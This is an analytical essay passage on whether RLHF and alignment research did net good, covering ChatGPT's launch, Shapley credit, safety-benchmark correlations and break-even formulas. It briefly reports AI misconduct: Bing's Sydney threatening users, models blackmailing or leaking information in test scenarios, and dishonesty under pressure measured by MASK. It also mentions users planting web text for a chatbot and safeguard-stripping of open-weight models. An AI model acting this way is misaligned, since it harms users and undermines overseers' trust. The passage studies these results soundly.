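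John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, gave some support to each side in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Asked whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public tools, he said they could have come "decently close" if they had been able to fine-tune GPT-3.5. But he didn't think one round of training on human-written answers would have been enough. People would have had to correct the model's answers and train it on the corrections several times, which he said begins to resemble reinforcement learning. He also thought OpenAI could have come close by adding a chat interface to an instruction-following model it had released shortly before ChatGPT. That supports the interface as an explanation, though OpenAI had also trained that model with reinforcement learning.

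Habryka's best evidence came after the discussion had begun, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, was soon insulting and threatening users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed that the next best method after RLHF produced a chatbot that a company couldn't sell.

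But Microsoft may have trained Sydney badly. One participant pointed out that it often repeated itself, a fault that text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA chatbot didn't have, although their developers hadn't used RLHF either. Sydney could also search the web, and some users tried to plant text online for it to find. Habryka offered to bet that more supervised training wouldn't fix Sydney. The episode is weak evidence because it involves only one product, and the account of how Microsoft trained it is a guess.

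A better version of Habryka's argument would be that a company decides whether to release a chatbot largely by how bad its worst answers are, and RLHF may do more to prevent terrible answers than to improve good ones. If so, a chatbot fine-tuned only on supervised examples could have impressed as many people as ChatGPT did in its first week and still have been too embarrassing to keep online. Christiano seems more likely to be right about the size of the initial surprise, and Habryka may be right about what it took to turn ChatGPT into a lasting business.

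### Adding ability or drawing it out

Schulman said in the MIT Technology Review account that ChatGPT and the earlier models hardly differed on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable." This suggests that RLHF mainly made existing abilities easier to use rather than adding new ones.

One way to tell the difference is to give the base model many attempts. If it has a chance $p$ of solving a problem each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

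$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. If training raises its success rate on a single attempt to 60%, training has mostly made an existing ability more reliable. If the base model fails thousands of times at a task the trained model can do, training has probably added a new ability. GPT-3 answered one of Ouyang and colleagues' questions about code about half the time even without careful prompting, so in this case RLHF mostly drew out an ability that GPT-3 already had.

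Evidence from 2025 makes it unlikely that light post-training can supply much factual knowledge that a base model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models didn't recover the missing biology even after a lot of further training on the subject, though those models were small.

Post-training now seems to improve models' skills much more than it once did. Schulman told Patel that most of GPT-4's improvement in the year or so after its release came from post-training. The improvement was about 100 points on a rating scale borrowed from chess, which means people would prefer the newer version about 64% of the time. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, post-training alone seems to have made GPT-4o much more persuasive. The experiments don't show whether this skill was new, since the base model might have been able to persuade people with the right prompt. But Lambert, writing in 2026, doubts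 that hidden ability explains what the most heavily trained models can do.

RLHF may also have sped up later capability work, an effect that neither Christiano nor Habryka estimated. To use RLHF, OpenAI had to learn to run reinforcement learning on large language models. Developers now use reinforcement learning to make models more capable at mathematics, programming and long tasks. If experience with RLHF brought this forward by even a few months, that could matter more than the money that followed ChatGPT. The link is plausible, but nobody has shown how much RLHF contributed to today's methods, and researchers who wanted better mathematics models had their own reasons to try reinforcement learning.

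### If someone else would have done it

Christiano was confident that somebody would eventually have applied RLHF to language models. Schulman's team had turned to language models after GPT-3, and Christiano expected that the team would have found RLHF or something equally good. Google had also built the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, though Schulman told Patel that these were closer to base models specialised for chat and that people used them mostly for fun.

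Habryka didn't think Schulman was a good example, because Schulman was partly motivated by safety himself. If alignment researchers had persuaded one another that RLHF would speed up AI, Schulman might have avoided it too. Habryka wanted to see an RLHF team with no connection to Christiano or his colleagues. Anthropic was the only other laboratory he knew of with its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

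This is a good objection to the particular example, since a person who would have stopped for the same reason as you can't count as your replacement. But it doesn't show that RLHF depended on alignment researchers for long. By 2022 OpenAI knew that its customers preferred models trained this way, and companies were likely to use such a valuable technique whatever alignment researchers thought of it.

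One critic tried to turn the argument against Christiano, saying that his work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and was harmful if they wouldn't have, because it sped up AI. Christiano replied that most work in science and engineering matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that any harm still has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right on both points. The critic assumes that others would have developed RLHF either right away or never, when they would most likely have developed it later.

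Christiano suggested measuring ChatGPT's effect by how much spending it moved forward and by how long. If ChatGPT caused companies to spend an extra $10 billion a year, but another chatbot would have had the same effect six months later, ChatGPT added about $5 billion in total. The obvious candidate for that other chatbot is GPT-4, which Schulman says finished training in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and which OpenAI released in March 2023. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement, ChatGPT's head start was less than four months.

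If OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, a polished GPT-4 would still have appeared within months. However, OpenAI also used its instruction-following methods, including reinforcement learning, on GPT-4, so without RLHF it would have had to find another way to polish both models. Much of the exchange moves between the effect of releasing ChatGPT and the effect of RLHF, which makes the estimates look more directly opposed than they are.

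To be worthwhile, developing RLHF early also had to benefit alignment research. Christiano hoped RLHF would lead quickly to methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides while a person judges, and to methods that break a hard task into parts people can check. He later said that these methods needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. Until those models arrived, researchers could have pursued ideas that worked at a smaller scale. Christiano found this the most convincing argument against the value of his work. It weakens the case for starting early because it reduces the benefit of the head start without reducing the drawbacks.

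### Credit that adds up to more than the total

Christiano also objected to how Habryka assigned credit. ChatGPT was one of many influences on AI investment, including the invention of the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), the release of GPT-3, Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI and decisions inside Google. If each gets credit on the scale that Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total could be many times the variation in investment to be explained.

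Christiano later offered a partial defence of Habryka's figure himself. When influences are independent, their variances add up, but their sizes don't. Suppose that 100 unrelated events each push investment up or down by $10 billion. Some of the pushes cancel out, so the typical swing in the total is

$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$$

or $100 billion, although the 100 effects taken separately come to $1,000 billion. It can therefore be true that each event moved investment by $10 billion, even though the sum is ten times the typical swing.

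The credits given to each cause also add up to more than the total effect when the causes need one another, as they did in ChatGPT's launch. In the invented figures below, the launch's effect is 100 units, and its three causes are a capable base model, RLHF and a free chat interface.

| Causes present | Effect |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10 |
| Base model and RLHF | 30 |
| Base model and chat interface | 50 |
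| All three | 100 |
| Any combination without the base model | 0 |

The simplest way to measure a cause's contribution is to remove the cause and see how much of the effect disappears. Removing the base model eliminates all 100 units, removing RLHF eliminates 50, and removing the interface eliminates 70. These add up to 220 units, although there are only 100 to explain, because a unit that depends on several causes is counted once for each of them.

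The Shapley value divides the total among the causes without counting anything twice. As in the Hugging Face example, it averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could arrive.

| Order of arrival | Base model adds | RLHF adds | Interface adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, RLHF, interface | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Base model, interface, RLHF | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| RLHF, base model, interface | 30 | 0 | 70 |
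| Interface, base model, RLHF | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| RLHF, interface, base model | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Interface, RLHF, base model | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The averages add up to 100. RLHF's share is 20, less than half the drop that removing it would cause, because it shares credit for the units that also depended on the other two causes.

Most of the disagreement between Christiano and Habryka comes down to one entry, the value of the base model with a chat interface but no RLHF. If that value is $x$ and everything else stays the same, RLHF's Shapley value is

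$$\frac{20 + 2(100-x)}{6}$$

If $x$ is 50 units, which is closer to Habryka's view, RLHF's share is 20. If supervised training would have done nearly as well, as Christiano believed, $x$ might be 90, and RLHF's share falls to about 7. Removing RLHF would then lose only 10 units instead of 50. The result depends heavily on what "no RLHF" means. A raw base model behind a chat window might be worth very little, while a model with several rounds of supervised training might be worth almost as much as ChatGPT.

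When deciding whether to include a component, the right measure is the effect of removing it. If OpenAI had already settled on the base model and interface and was considering whether to use RLHF, leaving it out would have reduced the attention to the launch by 50 units in the first example. A Shapley value of 20 would have understated that effect, whether the company wanted the attention or feared it. The comparison should also include any replacement. If a supervised method would have recovered 40 of those 50 units, leaving out RLHF would have reduced attention by only 10.

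The Shapley value is better for dividing credit or blame after the event. If the people behind the base model, RLHF and the interface each accepted responsibility for all the harm that depended on their work, the total would be more than twice the harm that occurred. But Shapley shares depend on how one lists the causes. Suppose the base model counts as two causes, a network design and the computing power to train it, and is useless without both. Together they now receive 65 units instead of 50, and RLHF's share falls from 20 to about 14, even though the launch is unchanged and removing RLHF would still reduce the total by 50 units.

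## From single harms to a judgement of net social impact

Judging the net impact of alignment work requires an estimate of how much it changes each harm and a way to add up those changes. The most obvious evidence of the changes is scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how safely models behave, but a model can score higher either because it behaves better or just because it is more capable.

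### Do safety scores follow capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety scores follow general capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They first gave each model a single capability score. They ran 26 chat models and 27 base models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, common sense and medicine, and put the results on a common scale. A method called principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the 12 results that best separates the models from one another:

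$$C_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j \, z_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s result on test $j$ and $w_j$ is that test's weight. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models and 78% among the base models, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. If $d_i$ is the gap between model $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ models with no ties, the correlation is

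$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite and about 0 when they are unrelated. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the correlation is 0.8.

In the table, which gives some of the results for chat models, a higher score always means a safer model.

| What the safety score measures | Correlation with capability |
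|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Writing answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

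Two capability tests correlate with each other at about 0.68 on average, so Ren and colleagues concluded that a safety test that correlates with capability about as strongly largely measures capability. About half of the safety tests they examined did. Scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics correlated closely with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves did not. Ren and colleagues warn against assuming that this pattern holds for a new test without measuring it.

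The choice of formula can matter as much as the property being measured. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy among the chat models, while another, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score also improves with accuracy, so a company could improve its score by training a larger, more accurate model that is no better calibrated.

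### What the correlations leave out

These correlations can't show how much alignment work helped. Suppose three models would score 40, 50 and 60 on safety without alignment training, and 70, 80 and 90 with it. The training adds 30 points to each score but doesn't change the ranking, so the correlation between safety and capability stays the same. The chat models in the study had already been through post-training, and the companies that make the most capable models may also spend the most on alignment.

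Calibration is a real example of a change that the correlation doesn't show. Calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, though its correlation with accuracy stayed low in both groups. This suggests post-training made models worse at judging their own uncertainty.

The correlations are more useful for estimating the baseline. A property that improves as models become more capable will probably improve without safety research, so research on it adds less. Ren and colleagues therefore want researchers to concentrate on problems that remain or get worse as models grow. By this standard, sycophancy and knowledge of weapons deserve more attention than common misconceptions.

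Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for research. Their data don't support such a broad conclusion. The alignment benchmarks they used measure which answers people prefer, and people prefer knowledgeable ones. Such tests provide almost no evidence about whether an agent would break into another company's servers. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks may miss the rare failures that worry alignment researchers most.

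### Newer measurements

Later studies have mostly found that good behaviour doesn't come automatically with capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by some of the same researchers, separates honesty from accuracy. It establishes what a model believes by asking neutral questions, then puts the model under pressure to say something else. Across 27 models, the computing used in training had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Telling two small Llama models to be honest raised their honesty scores by 12% and 9%. That result is closer to what we need to judge alignment work, because it compares the same model with and without the instruction.

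*PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between users' ratings of a model's general quality and the model's tendency to avoid harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated models and also among the most likely to take harmful actions.

A correlation can also disappear when researchers control for other differences. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where the models did better on a general knowledge test (a correlation of −0.47). Removing the average differences between models and between languages brought the correlation to −0.03.

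The closest follow-up to Ren's study also shows how much the results depend on which models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents. Two of the benchmarks showed an apparent tradeoff across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

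More capable models in Wang's study were better at customer service tasks but also more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and avoiding such misconduct was −0.44 for 21 models but only −0.16 for 40, and we can't tell from the data whether the difference is more than chance. Ren's weaker correlations are also uncertain. With 26 independent models, a correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6, and models from the same company are not really independent.

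Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety from one company to another. This is some evidence that companies' training choices affect safety, but the study included only a few models from each company and can't identify which choices made the difference. None of these benchmarks measures harm to people, so even a perfect one would supply only part of an estimate of net social impact.

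### When the benefits outweigh the harms

Suppose that someone has somehow estimated the effect of alignment work on the two worst outcomes. The work lowers the chance of a misalignment catastrophe by $a$ and raises the chance of a misuse catastrophe by $m$, both measured against the same baseline. If a misalignment catastrophe does harm $H$ and a misuse catastrophe is $r$ times as bad, the work prevents $aH$ of expected harm and adds $m r H$. It does more good than harm if $aH > mrH$. Dividing by $H$ gives the break-even condition:

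$$a > r m$$

In an invented example, alignment work cuts the chance of a misalignment catastrophe from 10% to 6%, a fall of $a = 4$ percentage points, and raises the chance of a misuse catastrophe from 2% to 4%, a rise of $m = 2$ percentage points. Let a misalignment catastrophe do 100 units of harm.

| Value of $r$ | Expected harm prevented | Expected harm added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equally bad) | 4 | 2 | 2 units less harm |
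| 3 (misuse three times as bad) | 4 | 6 | 2 units more harm |

The result changes sign at $r = a/m$, which is 2 here. Two people who agree on all four probabilities could therefore still disagree about whether the work was worth doing.

As in the earlier calculation, the starting risk of misalignment can also determine whether the work does net good or net harm. If that risk were 4% and the work cut it by the same two-fifths, $a$ would be 1.6 points and the work would do net harm even at $r = 1$. If it were 50%, $a$ would be 20 points, and misuse would have to be more than ten times as bad for the work to do net harm.

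The value of $r$ depends partly on what kind of misuse the work makes more likely. A biological attack that kills thousands is far less harmful than human extinction, so $r$ would be well below 1. The value for a permanent dictatorship is less clear. People might hope to outlive a human ruler, which suggests a value below 1, but a cruel ruler might deliberately cause suffering that an indifferent machine would not. If the work makes several kinds of misuse more likely, $r$ should be the average of their values, weighted by how much each kind contributes to $m$.

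Some measures avoid the problem. If outside testing before release lowers both risks, $m$ is negative and the condition holds for any positive $r$. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a large increase in funding for current alignment techniques is not guaranteed to lower both.

The value of $a$ can also be negative. In a talk titled *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger describes a "ditch of danger". Companies have little reason to use a badly aligned system. Once it is aligned well enough to do useful work, they have a strong reason to use it, even though it still isn't trustworthy. Suppose companies run 100 agents that each have a 5% chance of causing a serious accident. The expected number of accidents is 5. Better alignment cuts the chance to 1%, so companies run 10,000 agents, and the expected number rises to 100. Further work cuts the chance to 0.01%,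 and the expected number falls to 2 even with 20,000 agents. The first improvement makes things worse on its own, so its value depends on how soon the second follows.

### Critch's objection

In the formula, $m$ is a property of a technique, but the same technique may help a hospital in one country and the secret police in another. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who works on risks to humanity, argued in 2024 that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself. Whether an advance helps depends on who receives it and what they do with it, so researchers need a model of how society will use their work.

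Critch applies this even to work that sounds harmless. Someone can ask an obedient AI system to help build a dangerous one, or ask a truthful system technical questions for the same purpose. Tools for understanding how a model works internally help its developers improve it, which may intensify a race between companies. He also thinks advances in alignment almost always speed up AI, because companies quickly use them to improve their products and their own programming tools. But he doesn't think speed is always bad, because if AGI arrives later, developers may have built up so much spare computing power that its abilities grow abruptly.

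One reader replied that a field can be worth working on without being certain to help. If AI is much more likely to destroy the world because nobody can specify its goals than because it obeys the wrong people, research on obedience is a good bet even without a detailed account of who will use the AI. This amounts to claiming that $a$ in the break-even condition is at least as large as any plausible value of $rm$. The reply is a good answer to the demand for a detailed social model, but it still depends on a rough one, because judging obedience to the wrong people to be the smaller danger requires beliefs about society.

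Other readers suggested kinds of work that might escape the objection. One proposed aligning AI with human flourishing instead of its users' wishes. Critch shared the aim but replied that nobody can check whether purely technical work serves it without considering who will use the results. Another reader proposed public demonstrations of danger, such as showing how easily people can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. A third answered that this work helps because the researchers publish it, and that a private company doing the same research in secret would only learn how to remove the safeguards.

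That exchange supports Critch's main point, because a finding's effect depends on who gets it. But researchers can't predict every use, and refusing to act without a reliable forecast also has drawbacks. A more practical standard would be to name the likely users of a method, ask what each would do without it, and look for an easy change that would reduce the worst uses.

### Attention to present harms

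The break-even condition also leaves out what the researchers and money could have achieved elsewhere. Aaron Snoswell argues in The Conversation that thinking of safety as alignment draws attention away from bias, misuse and exploitative labour in existing AI systems. He objects that the goals of alignment research are vague, that technical fixes don't address who profits from AI, and that technologists shouldn't decide which risks and values count. He accepts that alignment research may still be useful.

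The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* focuses on commercial incentives. It argues that RLHF is well suited to making chatbots people will pay for and mostly changes how a model sounds, so companies can present ordinary product development as protection against catastrophe. It also argues that constant talk of very powerful AI encourages people to trust AI with important decisions, which is one of the conditions for a catastrophe. The essay doesn't call for ending alignment research.

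If the same effort would have prevented $d$ units of harm elsewhere, the condition becomes

$$aH - mrH > d$$

In the example with $r = 1$, alignment work prevents 2 more units of harm than it adds. It would still be a poor use of resources if the same people could have prevented 3 units by working on biased benefit decisions or sexual deepfakes.

The evidence for a large $d$ is thin. A *Science* article excerpted in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?* notes that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current systems. That timing fits the critics' argument, but the companies could have cut those teams to save money, regardless of what they spent on alignment. A better test would be to find out what alignment researchers and their funders would otherwise have supported. A company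 that moves staff from content moderation to alignment takes resources away from work on AI's present harms, but a donor who would otherwise have paid for malaria nets does not.

Snoswell's criticism also covers only part of alignment work, because the field he describes mostly studies hypothetical future systems. OpenAI's tests for sycophancy, by contrast, are alignment work on a present harm. His objection is much stronger against neglecting such harms than against training models to behave better.

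### Which technology arrives first

Another approach is to judge research by whether it brings forward protection more than danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in *Superintelligence*. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, compare it to climate policy, in which governments speed up low-emission technologies. Solar panels reduce harm by replacing coal plants, so having them sooner helps even if total energy use stays the same.

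Sandberg gives a much older example in *Differential Technology Development*. In China's Warring States period, the followers of Mo Zi tried to prevent wars of aggression by spreading knowledge of how to defend cities. But better defence can also help an attacker, since a ruler whose own city is safe can send more soldiers abroad.

For AI, suppose a dangerous system arrives at time $D$ and effective protection against it arrives later, at time $P$. The world is unprotected for $P - D$. If a project brings the danger forward by $x$ months and the protection forward by $y$ months, the new gap is

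$$(P-y)-(D-x) = (P-D)+x-y$$

so the project shortens the gap only if $y > x$. If the gap was going to be 24 months, a project with $x = 3$ and $y = 12$ cuts it to 15, while one with the figures reversed extends it to 33. Habryka and Christiano argued over $x$ for the launch of ChatGPT, but judging RLHF this way also requires an estimate of $y$, the time it saved in developing better safety methods.

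Speeding up a dangerous technology can sometimes help produce the protection against it. OpenAI learned how its agents used message boards by running the agents, and nobody could have tested a fix for that behaviour on a model too weak to show it. The time when the danger arrives and the time when the protection arrives may therefore be linked, and slowing all AI research could delay both equally.

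The comparison with solar panels is also limited because a company or government can retrain an aligned model to serve a different purpose, whereas a solar panel can't easily become a coal plant. Alignment work may protect people from misalignment while making misuse happen sooner, so each danger needs its own comparison.

### A field, a project and a person

A field can do good overall while containing projects that do harm. Suppose alignment research as a whole lowers the risk from misalignment by $a = 4$ percentage points and raises the risk from misuse by $m = 2$, and that the two are equally bad. One project, a cheap way to retrain open-weight models, accounts for 0.1 points of $a$ and 0.5 points of $m$. The field is worth funding even with this project, but its net benefit would rise from 2 points to 2.4 without it. A funder who approved every project because alignment research is good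 overall would miss this, as would a critic who rejected the field because of one harmful project.

Even if current techniques made the alignment field harmful overall, a project on resisting jailbreaks could still be worthwhile because it doesn't give anyone a new way to steer a model. For an individual researcher, the choice of project may therefore matter more than whether the field is good on average.

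Personal responsibility depends on more than the size of a person's effect. Suppose two researchers each publish a method that a government later uses for censorship. One asked who might use it and withheld the software that made it easy to apply, while the other never considered the question. The second is more blameworthy even if both methods increased censorship by the same amount. The officials who ordered the censorship are also responsible. A Shapley value can divide the harm among these causes, but it can't show what each person should have foreseen.

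One of Critch's readers expected that if researchers judged their own projects, optimistic people would do too much risky work and cautious people too little. Suppose ten teams, working independently, discover a method that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one team publishes it is about 65%, and the other teams can't prevent this by staying silent. If the teams compare their reasoning before anyone publishes, an optimistic team may learn why the others held back.
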